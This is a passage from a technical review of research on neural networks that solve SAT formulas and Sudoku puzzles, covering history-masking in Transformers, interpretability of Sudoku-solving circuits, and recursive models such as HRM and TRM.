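Localization makes the current state easy to access but doesn't ensure that the model uses it. A solver that always chooses variables by the same rules produces records with regular patterns, so past steps can help predict the next step even though they don't affect whether it is correct. Training rewards any method that predicts the record well. Phua and colleagues call it *history entanglement* when a model gives different answers for the same state because the earlier steps differ.

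*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) had described a similar failure in networks that learn to drive or control robots by imitation. Suppose a network learns from a recording of a car that waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. If the network always repeats the previous action, it predicts every step correctly except one, but it would never set off if it drove the car. In six simulated robot tasks, Wen and colleagues found that the imitators' next actions were easier to predict from their earlier ones than the expert's were, and that imitators with more predictable actions tended to do worse. The parallel with SAT is not exact, because a robot may need past observations to work out things like speed, whereas a localized decision block already contains the whole search state.

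### Blocking the earlier blocks

*Selective State Attention* prevents the model from using past steps by applying a fixed mask that limits which positions each token can attend to. A token in a decision block can attend to the formula, 32 memory tokens, and earlier tokens in its own block, but not to any other block. The memory tokens attend only to the formula. The mask adds no parameters and requires no change to the training data or objective.

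Position numbers could still reveal how many steps came before, so the full version restarts the numbering in every block. The model's output then depends only on the formula and the current block. The first layer can use only these two sources, so its results contain nothing about earlier steps, and neither do those of any later layer.

The mask prevents the model from using its history, but the model can still make bad decisions. For example, it could always continue, even when it should backtrack.

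### Solving formulas with 50 variables

In the main experiment, Phua and colleagues trained six-layer models with about six million parameters on 5,000 solver records containing roughly 150,000 decisions. They tested the models on 200 formulas with 50 variables and 4.0 clauses per variable, each built around a hidden solution. They ran each model in two ways. In the first, the record kept growing, as in training. In the second, the external code deleted all earlier blocks before every decision and supplied only the formula and the current state.

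The table shows the percentage of formulas solved. In the last column, the history is again removed, and the variable is chosen at random instead of by the model.

| Model | Training data | Growing record | History removed | Random variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 5,000 full records | 16.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Masked Transformer | 5,000 full records | 28.9 | 93.4 | 89.5 |
| Ordinary Transformer | 5,000 single states | – | 69.3 | 44.9 |
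| Ordinary Transformer | 100,000 single states | – | 93.0 | 86.0 |
| Small MLP on state features | at least 100,000 single states | – | 99.2 | 100.0 |

The gap between 4.8 and 93.4 percent makes the ordinary model look worse than it is. In its training data, a late search state never came directly after the formula, so deleting the history gives it an unfamiliar input as well as less information. The masked model could not attend to the deleted blocks even before the deletion.

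The ordinary model trained on 100,000 single states is an important control because it does about as well as the masked model without using a mask. Transformers can evidently learn to search from the current state, and their difficulty comes from being trained on full records. The small MLP does even better, so the state features contain enough information for a simple network.

The masked model can't read the earlier blocks, so it is less clear why it solves only 28.9 percent of formulas when the record is kept. Phua and colleagues attribute this to position numbers beyond the range seen in training. The limited token budget probably matters too. With the record kept, the masked model ran out of tokens on 70.3 percent of formulas, which accounts for nearly all of its failures. With the record removed, it ran out on 6.6 percent. In a related test on colouring graphs with 30 nodes, raising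 the budget from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased the masked model's success rate from 69.5 to 97 percent, while the ordinary model's stayed at 68.5 percent.

That comparison is fairer to the ordinary model because both models worked with the growing record they had trained on. The masked model also did better in this format on 3-SAT with 30 variables, solving 93.5 percent of formulas, compared with 62.5 percent for the ordinary model. The ordinary model wrongly concluded that 35.5 percent were unsatisfiable, a mistake the masked model never made. Both results come from a single training run per model. On graphs with 50 nodes, the masked model solved 96.2 percent and the ordinary one 0.2 percent, averaged over three runs.

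Other ways of weakening the influence of history did not work. Phua and colleagues trained one model with half of the earlier blocks hidden at random and another with only the last three blocks kept. With the history removed, neither model solved more than 4 percent of the formulas. A model trained with its history blanked out solved 4.2 percent in both conditions, which is odd because training on single states works well. Some detail of the training format must matter in addition to access to history.

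If a program can supply the current state, the simplest solution may be to give the model only that state. Phua and colleagues suggest doing this with existing language models by clearing and rebuilding their context before each step. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) proposes a similar change to training. After every action, a program or a second model computes the new state, and the language model receives that state instead of a list of its past actions.

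### The same state after different histories

Phua and colleagues tested directly for history entanglement by collecting pairs of searches that had reached the same state by different routes and comparing each model's most likely action in the two searches. Over 28,420 comparisons on 3-SAT, the actions matched 71 percent of the time for the ordinary model and 100 percent of the time for the masked model. The masked model's result confirms that the mask works as intended but is not a separate finding about what the model learned.

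Not all of the other 29 percent are errors, because an action can be a guess or a backtrack, and several guesses may be equally good in the same state. Disagreement shows that the history affects the ordinary model's choice, but not that it makes the choice worse.

A second test therefore covered only the decision to continue or backtrack. It used 1,314 states, of which 113 contained an exposed conflict. The ranking score in the table is the probability that the model rates backtracking as more likely in a randomly chosen state with a conflict than in one without. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

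| Model | History | Ranking score | False backtracks | Missed conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | kept | 0.944 | 2.9% | 51.0% |
| Ordinary | removed | 0.772 | 2.7% | 98.6% |
| Masked | kept or removed | 0.904 | 9.2% | 53.6% |

The ordinary model misses almost every conflict when its history is removed, but with its history it does slightly better than the masked model on all three measures. The mask makes the decision independent of the past but no more accurate on these states.

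The masked model's advantage in complete searches must then come partly from something else, and its guesses are a likely source. When Phua and colleagues added a perfect detector of dead ends to both models and kept the growing record, the masked model solved every formula. The ordinary model solved 46.3 percent on average, with very large differences between training runs. Dependence on history therefore seems to harm the choice of variables and values as well as the decision to backtrack.

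### False backtracks and missed conflicts

A model can miss more than half of the exposed conflicts and still solve 93.4 percent of the formulas because missing a dead end only wastes time on a branch that cannot succeed. A false backtrack is more harmful, since it can discard a branch that contains a solution, and the search never returns to it.

Phua and colleagues measured the effects of both kinds of error by adding random errors to a perfect detector of dead ends. The search could still backtrack as usual when it exposed a conflict. It solved every formula even when the detector missed half of the dead ends. But when the search wrongly abandoned 10 percent of the states that could still lead to a solution, the success rate fell to 88.6 percent, and at 30 percent it fell to 17.4 percent.

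False backtracks are so harmful because a single one cuts off a path to a solution. If the path passes M decisions and the model wrongly backtracks at each with probability a, the model keeps the path with probability (1 − a)^M. With the masked model's rate of 9.2 percent and 20 decisions, this is about 15 percent. The model does far better in practice, most likely because many of these formulas have several solutions, and the model fails only if it cuts off the paths to all of them.

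### How much the external code contributes

The formulas are also easy for this kind of search. With the same external code, a program that guesses at random but always backtracks at a conflict solved every formula with 50 variables. The model's score of 93.4 percent therefore mainly measures how rarely it causes a search to fail that would have succeeded without it. This explains why replacing the masked model's choice of variable with a random one lowers its score by only about four percentage points.

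On random satisfiable formulas with 75 variables, near the hardest clause-to-variable ratio, random guessing solved 57.5 percent, the masked model 11.4 percent, and the ordinary model 6.4 percent. Both models kept the growing record in this test, so the token budget may explain part of the gap, but the result is no evidence that the models' guesses help. Phua and colleagues present the experiments as a diagnosis of how Transformers learn from records and don't claim to have built a competitive solver.

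The models also depend on the form in which they receive the state. When Phua and colleagues removed the annotations showing what propagation had found about each variable, the masked model solved only 4.7 percent of the 50-variable formulas, although its input still included the clauses. A simplified version of the formula worked as well as the annotations, even with the history removed. The masked model apparently needs the results of propagation in a directly usable form and has not learned to derive them from the clauses. Without any external code, every model's success rate is negligible. The models of Pan and colleagues worked without external code, but on formulas with at most 20 variables.

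All of the test formulas were satisfiable, so the experiment did not test whether the model can recognize unsatisfiable ones. On an unsatisfiable formula, every branch is a dead end, so a false backtrack does not make the final answer wrong. The experiment did not include matched pairs of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, which would expose a model that gave up on every branch.

### Dead ends that show no conflict

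Detecting dead ends in advance would help much more than recognizing exposed conflicts. Phua and colleagues measured the possible gain by running a conventional clause-learning solver at each branch of the masked model's search and stopping it after a fixed number of conflicts. With the growing record, the success rate rose from 31.1 percent without this solver to 45.9 percent with a limit of 10 conflicts and 79.1 percent with a limit of 50. Raising the limit to 100 added only one percentage point. So most of the dead ends that mattered were close to a contradiction, as in the six-clause formula, where trying both values of x₁ is enough to find one.

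Learned detectors achieved none of this gain. Phua and colleagues trained an MLP and a small Transformer on states correctly labeled by whether a solution was still possible. At the standard threshold, neither triggered a backtrack during search. Other thresholds either changed nothing or made the detectors discard branches with solutions, which lowered the success rate.

One possible cause is that the detectors were trained on states from the solver's records but had to classify states that the masked model had reached through its own guesses. Training on those states instead might help, and Phua and colleagues suggest it as a next step. An earlier attempt of this kind, with a different detector, became unstable after a few rounds of retraining and ended up solving almost nothing. Another possible cause is that the features do not contain the necessary information in a form that a single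 pass can use. After the guess x₂ in the six-clause formula, the list of variables shows only that x₁, x₃ and x₄ are open. The contradiction appears only when the clauses are combined, which is done by the external code in these experiments rather than by the models.

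## A Transformer trained to fill in Sudoku grids step by step

Pan and colleagues' study of written searches left open how a trained Transformer computes each deduction. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) looked for this computation in a Transformer that solves Sudoku by writing out deductions, guesses and backtracks. They traced one deduction rule to particular attention heads and neurons.

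### Sudoku as a formula

A Sudoku grid has nine rows and nine columns, and is divided into nine 3×3 boxes. Some of the 81 cells start with digits in them, called *clues*. The solver must fill in the rest so that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Simonis remarks in *Sudoku as a Constraint Problem* that newspaper readers who solve these puzzles are doing constraint programming without knowing it.

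We can write a puzzle as a formula with 729 variables, one for each combination of a cell and a digit. Each cell has a clause with nine literals, "the cell is 1, or the cell is 2, …, or the cell is 9". Clauses with two literals prevent a digit from appearing twice in the same row, column or box.

Suppose the cell in row 4 and column 2 is empty. Its row contains 1, 5 and 6, its column contains 2, 3 and 9, and its box contains 4 and 8. Unit propagation on the two-literal clauses makes eight of the cell's nine literals false, so the remaining one, "the cell is 7", must be true. Sudoku players call a digit absent from an empty cell's row, column and box a *candidate*, and an empty cell with only one candidate a *naked single*.

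A *hidden single* is a digit that has only one possible cell left in some row, column or box. Filling it in is also unit propagation if we add clauses such as "row 4 has a 7 in column 1, or in column 2, …, or in column 9". When neither rule applies, a solver has to use a more elaborate strategy or guess.

### The order of the cells

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, had earlier trained a Transformer to write Sudoku solutions by predicting one token at a time. They used an eight-layer decoder with 42 million parameters and 1.8 million puzzles, all solvable by seven strategies that people commonly use. Each training example listed the clues and then the remaining cells with their digits, without any guesses or mistakes. The order of those cells made an enormous difference:

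| Order of cells in training | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Order in which a solver fills them | 94.23% | 87.18% |
| Solver's order, with beam search | 98.03% | 94.21% |

With a fixed order, the model may have to fill in the first empty cell before any others, which can take a long chain of deductions in a single pass. The solver's order puts easy cells first, and each new digit makes later ones easier. The model still has to do some reasoning that the text leaves out, because five of the seven strategies remove candidates without filling in a digit. Beam search, in the last row, keeps the five most probable partial solutions at each step instead of one.

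When Shah and colleagues told the model which cell to fill next, it got 99.02 percent of the digits right. Most of its mistakes therefore came from picking a cell it couldn't yet solve.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the model keeps track of candidates. For every empty cell, they made the model choose a digit and took its k highest-scoring digits, where k was the solver's number of candidates for that cell. The average overlap with the solver's candidates was 93.19 percent when 35 cells were full and 99.37 percent when 75 were. They call this probing, but they read the model's output scores instead of training a classifier on its activations. They also took k from the solver and included only puzzles that the model solved. With 75 cells full, few cells can have more than one or two candidates, so the test mostly measures whether the model knows the right digit. The overlap at earlier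 positions is still notable, because the model wasn't trained to rank candidates for cells that the solver wasn't about to fill.

The solve rate depends on the choice of puzzles. Giannoulis and colleagues tested the same model on the original collection of three million puzzles, of which Shah and colleagues had kept 1.9 million, and it solved 67.16 percent. If the model did as well on the easier 1.9 million as before, it must have solved about a third of the rest, which the seven strategies can't solve, presumably by writing some digits before they followed from the clues. It had no way to take back a wrong digit. The model in a later master's project, Chu's *Stepwise Sudoku Reasoning Training using Transformers* (2026), had a similar limit. It solved about 78 percent of its puzzles and was nearly perfect on simple strategies but much weaker on complex ones.

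### Traces with guesses

Kniazev and Fijalkow used a Transformer of the same size but trained it on traces that include guesses, as Giannoulis and colleagues had done in their trial-and-error work. The solver that wrote the traces combines constraint propagation with search, following Norvig's *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (2006). Each placement, such as 7 in row 4 and column 2, is a single token. The solver writes all available naked singles in random order and turns to hidden singles only when no naked single is left. If there are no hidden singles either, it writes a token that opens a guess and picks one of the cells with the fewest candidates. After a contradiction, it writes a token that closes the branch and tries a different digit.

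The model trained on 2.7 million puzzles and solved 97.5 percent of 150,000 new ones, with 98.4 percent of cells correct. These two figures imply that nearly two thirds of the cells are wrong in an average failed puzzle, so the model rarely fails by getting just a few digits wrong. Either an early mistake spoils the later deductions or the search never reaches a solution. As Giannoulis and colleagues found, nearly all randomly generated puzzles need at most one guess, so this solve rate mostly reflects reliable deduction. (Sudoku-Extreme, a collection used to test recurrent models, has much harder puzzles.)

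### Rows, columns and boxes instead of cells

Earlier studies had trained Transformers on records of Othello games and found that the models' activations represent the board square by square. Kniazev and Fijalkow expected the same for Sudoku. They trained linear probes on the model's activations for 5,120 puzzles, taken at the token that marks the end of the clues, and tested the probes on 1,280 other puzzles.

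| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in a cell | 81 | about 80% |
| Whether a digit is a candidate in a cell | 729 | 100% |
| Whether a row, column or box already contains a digit | 243 | 100% |

The second and third kinds of probe become perfect in the middle layers. The second kind doesn't need a separate representation of candidates, because a digit is a candidate exactly when it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. A probe can therefore add up the activations along the three directions for "7 is in row 4", "7 is in column 2" and "7 is in this box", and check whether the total is low.

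If this account is right and the three directions are perpendicular and equally long, the candidate probes for the same digit in two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if the cells share one row, column or box, 2/3 if they share two of these, and 0 if they share none. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In layer 6, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 for cells that share one, 0.65 for cells that share two, and values near zero for cells that share none. This close match is better evidence for the row, column and box representation than the perfect accuracy is.

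Perfect accuracy by itself is weak evidence of deduction. Each digit appears at most once in a row, so an attention head could detect a 7 in row 4 just by adding up the clues. The lower accuracy of the cell probes is more informative. If the vector contained all the clues in linear form, the cell probes would succeed too, so the model must have lost some detail about where in a row or column each digit is. The vector's size may have contributed to this, since its 576 entries are enough for 243 independent directions but not for 729.

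To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow intervened on 300 puzzles. For each one, they compared the activations at the end of the clues with those one step later, after a digit was placed in a cell. They copied only three components of the later activations into the earlier ones, those along the probe directions for that digit in the cell's row, column and box. If the model relies on these directions, it should treat the digit as already present and stop placing it there.

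As expected, the placement's average score before the softmax fell at layer 4, from 16.8 to −7.9, and the model's first choice changed in 99.7 percent of cases. The new first choice was a legal placement on the original grid in 73 percent of cases, so the intervention had not simply scrambled the computation.

The change in first choice is less convincing because the same test also changed it at least 95 percent of the time in the earliest layers, where the stable representation does not yet exist. The size of the drop distinguishes the layers better, at 9 to 15 for the first three points tested and 19 to 25 for the others. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no comparison with random directions of the same size, and they list using only one kind of patching as a limitation. A more specific test would change only the direction for "7 is in row 4" and check whether the scores for 7 fall across the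 whole row while the scores for other digits stay the same.

### The change at layer 4

Kniazev and Fijalkow next applied the probes trained on each layer to every other layer without retraining them. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on all later layers, but those from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on one another. From layer 4 on, the model therefore represents the presence of a digit in the same directions.

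The probes' accuracy fell towards zero at later positions in the trace, as the grid filled up, because their thresholds were fixed. In a nearly full grid, almost every row contains almost every digit, so a threshold fitted to sparse grids no longer works. The ranking score, which does not depend on a threshold, stayed at about 1.0 for the probes from layers 4 to 7.

Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that layer 4 separates the layers that build the representation from those that use it. The transfer test relies only on probes, so it shows when the directions become stable but not when other parts of the model start using them. It therefore supports the first half of the claim better than the second.

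The model's output weights also suggest that building and using may overlap. The output layer has one vector for each of the 729 placements, and a placement's score depends on how well the final activations match its vector. Vectors for the same digit in the same row have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, or 0.37 if the cells also share a box, while unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. The vectors for placing a 7 in row 4 therefore share a component. If a head records "7 is in row 4" by subtracting this component, it lowers the score of every 7 in the row at the same time.

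### Attention heads that rule out digits

Several attention heads in the middle layers do have this kind of effect. Kniazev and Fijalkow averaged the attention from the token at the end of the clues across 6,400 puzzles and found that many heads concentrate on one row, column or box, or on three neighbouring ones. Some heads cover several rows, columns or boxes, and some rows, columns and boxes get attention from several heads.

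To see what an attention head contributes, the researchers multiplied its output by the output layer's weights. One head attends mainly to the three middle columns. If a digit is already in one of these columns, the head lowers the scores for that digit throughout the column and slightly raises them in the other two. If the digit is absent from a column, the head raises the digit's scores there.

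This calculation captures only a head's direct effect on the output, so Kniazev and Fijalkow also ran a causal test on three heads. They replaced each head's output with its average over other puzzles and measured the scores of illegal placements, in which the digit is already present.

| Head | Region it covers | Change in its region | Change in a comparable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
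| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each head tested suppresses illegal placements only in its own region, as the account predicts. The effects are moderate. An increase of 1.43 in a placement's score makes it about four times as likely relative to one whose score stays the same, which may not be enough to make the model choose it. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report how often removing a head leads to an illegal placement. They tested three of the model's 64 heads this way, so causal evidence for the others is missing.

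The analysis also doesn't explain how a head's queries and keys direct its attention to particular clues, such as those in columns 4 to 6, though it does cover what the head does with the information it receives.

### Neurons that detect naked singles

The model has nearly always found the right digit for a naked single before the last layer's MLP. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the output layer to the activations entering that MLP for about 1.07 million naked singles. The correct digit had the highest score of the nine for its cell in 98.77 percent of cases.

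The last MLP helps the model choose which cell to fill. For each of its 3,456 neurons and each cell, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the neuron's average activation when the cell has exactly one candidate with its highest average for any other number of candidates. The difference was close to zero for most pairs but above 3.0 for 91 neurons. Every cell has at least one of these neurons, and ten cells have two.

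The output weights of these neurons raise the scores of all nine digits in the cell by almost the same amount and leave other cells nearly unchanged. The following scores, chosen for illustration, show why a uniform increase is enough:

| Placement | Before the last MLP | After the last MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in row 4, column 2 (naked single) | 8 | 19 |
| 3 in row 4, column 2 (illegal) | −2 | 9 |
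| 1 in a cell with two candidates | 10 | 10 |

The neuron adds 11 to the score of every digit in the cell, so 7 stays ahead of 3 and overtakes the placement in the other cell. This works even if the neuron doesn't encode which digit is correct. This mechanism fits the finding by Shah and colleagues that choosing the cell is harder than choosing the digit.

A causal test supports the account. In 1,000 grids with two naked singles, Kniazev and Fijalkow set the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill to their average activation. The score of the correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score of the other naked single rose by 0.66. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it confirms a specific prediction about which cell should be affected and has a control in the same grid. (The weights alone suggest an increase of about 3, but that is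 probably the effect per unit of activation, and these neurons' activations are well above 1 when they are on.)

Like the 3-SAT network that Pan and colleagues constructed, these neurons test whether a clause has only one literal left. That network needs attention to find the clauses because they differ between formulas. Sudoku's rules never change, so the model can have a dedicated neuron for each cell's clause. A Transformer trained on SAT would have to read the clauses from its input, so this result doesn't show that it would learn to propagate in the same way.

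Kniazev and Fijalkow don't trace how information about a cell's candidates reaches the 91 neurons. A neuron can't count the candidates by adding up how many digits are in the cell's row, column and box, because the same digit may appear in more than one of them. If each contains six digits, the cell could have anywhere from zero to three candidates. Some earlier part of the model has to account for this overlap. Because they don't explain this step, they go too far in calling the result an "end-to-end algorithmic account", even for naked singles.

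### Other traces and harder steps

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained one model of one size, and they leave open whether other sizes, or traces without backtracking, would produce the same circuit. The traces could matter a lot because their solver always writes naked singles before hidden ones, which rewards a model for recognizing cells with exactly one candidate. Giannoulis and colleagues used the same architecture, but their training accepts naked and hidden singles equally at each step. Looking for similar neurons in their model would help separate the effect of Sudoku's rules from the effect of the order in which the solver fills cells.

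The circuit also covers only the easiest deductions. To find a hidden single, the model must count the cells where a digit could go, not the digits that could go in a cell. To guess well, it must find a cell with few candidates when no cell has exactly one. It evidently does both well enough to solve most puzzles, but the study doesn't identify which parts of the model are responsible.

Backtracking creates a further problem for the attention heads. Pan and colleagues' traces copy the surviving assignment after each backtrack, but the Sudoku traces leave the placements from a failed branch in the text. If the model wrongly guessed 7 in row 4, a head that collects the digits in that row has to ignore that token once the branch is closed, but still count the placements made before the guess. Kniazev and Fijalkow report their probe scores by the number of empty cells and do not give separate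 scores for positions after a failed guess, where this problem would matter most.

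## Recurrent and diffusion models that revise a whole solution

The Sudoku model that Kniazev and Fijalkow studied writes one placement at a time and can't erase a wrong one. Other networks fill in the whole grid at once, then improve it by repeatedly applying the same few layers to the draft answer and a hidden state. They write no intermediate steps, so evidence about their algorithm has to come from how the drafts change or from the hidden state.

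### From the Hierarchical to the Tiny Recursive Model

Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) that October in *Less is More*.

TRM uses three sets of vectors, x, y and z, each with one vector per cell of the puzzle. The vectors in x encode the clues and never change. Those in y encode the current draft, and an output layer can turn them into a complete grid at any time by picking the highest-scoring digit for each cell. The vectors in z are the hidden state, which doesn't have to correspond to any grid.

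A single network with two layers updates both y and z. Its input includes x when it updates z but not when it updates y, so it can tell the two jobs apart. One improvement step takes 21 calls to this network:

| Calls | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | x, y and z | a new z after each call |
| 7 | y and z | a new draft y |
| 8 to 13 | x, y and z | a new z after each call |
| 14 | y and z | a new draft y |
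| 15 to 20 | x, y and z | a new z after each call |
| 21 | y and z | a new draft y |

Each later step starts from the y and z that the previous step produced. After 16 steps, the puzzle has passed through 672 layers, although the network has only about five million parameters.

TRM is trained with *deep supervision*, which compares the draft with the correct solution after every step and adjusts the weights immediately, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it receives. To save memory, the adjustment uses only the last seven network calls in each step, and the first 14 only update the draft. A small extra output estimates whether the draft is already correct, and if the estimate is positive, training moves on to another puzzle. At test time, TRM always runs all 16 steps.

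HRM has the same overall plan but uses two four-layer networks. One updates a "low-level" state often, and the other updates a "high-level" state less often. Wang and colleagues justified this arrangement by analogy with the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains it more simply, treating the high-level state as the draft and the low-level state as working memory.

The more consequential change is to training. HRM adjusts its weights using only the last two of the six network calls in a step. This shortcut is mathematically justified if the states have reached a *fixed point*, where another update would leave them unchanged. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that nothing guarantees a fixed point after four calls, and that the states in Wang and colleagues' own example were still changing. TRM doesn't need the assumption because it trains through a full cycle of calls.

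### Results on Sudoku-Extreme

Both models trained on 1,000 puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme collection, using 1,000 valid shuffled versions of each. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested TRM on about 423,000 other puzzles from the collection. *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (Zhou, Wu and Zanette, 2026) reports that the full training collection has 2.3 million puzzles that make a fast conventional solver backtrack more than ten times.

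HRM solved 55.0 percent of the test puzzles and TRM solved 87.4 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one feature of TRM at a time:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer calls | 79.5% |
| Attention between cells | 74.7% |
| One state instead of y and z | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut in training | 56.5% |

TRM loses nearly all of its advantage when it is trained with HRM's shortcut. The best version in the table replaces attention with an MLP, so it is not a Transformer. The MLP mixes the 81 cells using fixed weights, which suits Sudoku because the same cells always constrain each other. On 30×30 mazes, where the walls differ from one puzzle to the next, this version solved none and the version with attention solved 85.3 percent. SAT is more like the mazes, because the variables that constrain each other differ from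 one formula to the next.

A network of HRM's size solved no puzzles when it had to predict the grid in a single pass, so repetition matters. The evidence is mixed on whether a network needs two states. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained Transformers that refine a single state over 16 steps, and one of them solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. In the table above, however, TRM scores 15.5 points lower with a single state.

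Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. In their runs, a simple single-state TRM solved more than 99 percent of its training puzzles but fewer than 58 percent of new ones. They then made some parts of the state change slowly and read the answer from those parts alone. This version beat their rerun of TRM, which scored 88.3 percent, by 3.8 points. The separate draft may therefore matter mainly because it prevents overfitting.

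The best later result comes from Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, who applied the same training method to a message-passing network with about 32,000 parameters. It solved 98.7 percent of puzzles in a single run. When it ran 64 times with random noise and returned the answer it rated most likely to be correct, it solved 99.9 percent. Their test set had only 1,000 puzzles, and the network received the rules as a graph that connects each cell to the 20 cells it must differ from. TRM had to learn those connections from examples. (Glass and colleagues also cite a score of 99.90 percent by Drozdova and colleagues, for a diffusion network with a hidden state.)

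### Running the model past its last step

Suppose a draft has a 7 in two cells of the same row. The network might fix this by *propagation*, deducing from other cells which 7 is impossible. It might instead use *local search*, changing one 7 because the row breaks a rule and seeing whether the new draft is better. The network could also be described as *settling into a fixed point*, meaning that its updates carry the draft towards a state that no longer changes. This describes where the process ends but not how it gets there, so it is compatible with both propagation and local search. WalkSAT, for example, is a local search that stops changing its assignment once every clause is true.

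In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how a TRM's computation ends by running trained TRMs for 512 steps instead of 16. They used 1,000 Sudoku puzzles from a list that players had compiled of the hardest they knew.

| Version of TRM | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| MLP | 74.4% | 91.9% |

More than two thirds of the apparent failures at step 16 were therefore unfinished computations. In the attention version, the puzzles solved late took a median of 62 steps. Difficulty ratings didn't explain which puzzles stayed unsolved, and the unsolved puzzles had a slightly lower median rating.

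Until the model finds the solution, the size of each update to its hidden states stays roughly constant. In the attention version, the draft's vectors, y, change abruptly at the step where the solution appears. For puzzles solved late, the median relative change in y jumps from 0.24 to 0.88 at that step, and in 99.3 percent of them this is the largest change up to that point. The updates then become much smaller. Of the 875 puzzles this version solved, 859 stayed solved at every later step. The model lost the solution to the other 16 but had solved them again by the end.

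So the network reaches the solution in sudden jumps rather than by ever smaller corrections. Rodrigues and Kang found that the average number of wrong cells in HRM's drafts falls steadily over 16 steps, but an average can fall steadily even if each puzzle improves in jumps, as long as the jumps come at different times. Such jumps look more like a search that tries out drafts than a gradual accumulation of deductions, but one deduction can also set off many others, as often happens near the end of a Sudoku.

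Krishna and colleagues also tested whether the solved state is stable. They measured how much a small disturbance grows or shrinks in one step. A disturbance in the direction the state was already moving shrank to a median of 0.25 to 0.31 times its original size at step 512. In the most sensitive direction, it grew about 27-fold. They then let the network continue after a disturbance. Once the puzzle was solved, even disturbances in the most sensitive direction died out within 16 steps in the attention version, but they lasted longer in the MLP version.

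This is causal evidence of settling, but it covers only tiny disturbances around states that already contain the solution, so it doesn't explain how the network found it. A network can also settle on a wrong answer, and earlier studies cited by Krishna and colleagues found such spurious fixed points in HRM and TRM. In Krishna and colleagues' own experiment, the failures were mostly cases where the network didn't settle, and its states on unsolved puzzles were still changing strongly after 512 steps.

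### Swapping and freezing HRM's states

Rodrigues and Kang intervened on HRM while it was working on a puzzle. On Sudoku, they found that the high-level state holds the draft solution, as Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed. Freezing this state after the first step lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points. Freezing it later had a smaller effect, and by the ninth step the draft was nearly complete. Freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. When they moved a high-level state from a late step to an earlier one, accuracy improved slightly.

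They also transferred the high-level state from one puzzle to another. The output shifted towards the first puzzle's clues, and HRM even overwrote some of the clues it had received for the second. This is stronger evidence than erasing the state, which lowered the score by up to 26 points when done at the last step. The network decodes its answer from this state, so erasing it just before the end would do damage regardless of the state's earlier role.

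The two states have different roles in mazes than in Sudoku. From the fifth step on, replacing the low-level state with one from another maze reduced the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step. We therefore can't assume that what each state does on Sudoku applies to other tasks.

These experiments show that HRM stores a draft and builds on it. To tell local search from propagation, we would need to know what makes a particular cell change. A local search needs some signal that a rule is broken. HRM seems to have one, since linear probes on its final state detected whether a cell was part of a row, column or box violation with about 88 percent accuracy.

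Rodrigues and Kang tested whether HRM uses this information by removing the probe's direction from the activations. This had a small effect, no larger than removing random directions. The probes therefore provide no causal evidence of a violation detector, though HRM might still use the information if it also stores it in other directions. In the step-by-step Sudoku model, by contrast, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the model's next move by altering activations along their probes' directions.

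### Sparse features

The important part of the state might also not correspond to any rule a researcher thinks to probe for. Rodrigues and Kang therefore trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that reconstruct an activation vector from a few "features" in a large dictionary. The autoencoders learn these features from the activations alone, without labels such as "this row has a violation". If HRM relied on a small set of features, deleting the most active ones should do more harm than deleting random ones.

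| Network and task | 50 most active features deleted | 50 random features deleted |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| HRM, mazes | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| HRM retrained with longer gradients, Sudoku | −29.64 | −29.63 |

The numbers are percentage-point changes in correct cells for Sudoku and in valid paths for mazes. Neither choice of features has a reliable advantage. The last row tests whether HRM's training shortcut prevented important features from forming. Training through the earlier calls made the deletions far more damaging, but the two columns remained nearly equal.

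Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the state, but I think a poor reconstruction by the autoencoder would be a simpler explanation. In both columns, the network continues with this reconstruction in place of its own activation. If the reconstruction is poor, it could cause most of the damage by itself, and the choice of which 50 features to delete would hardly matter. Comparing the deletions with a reconstruction that keeps every feature would separate the effect of deleting features from the effect of reconstruction. Ranking features by activity is also a weak guide to their importance, because a feature can be very active without affecting the answer.

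### How far a change travels

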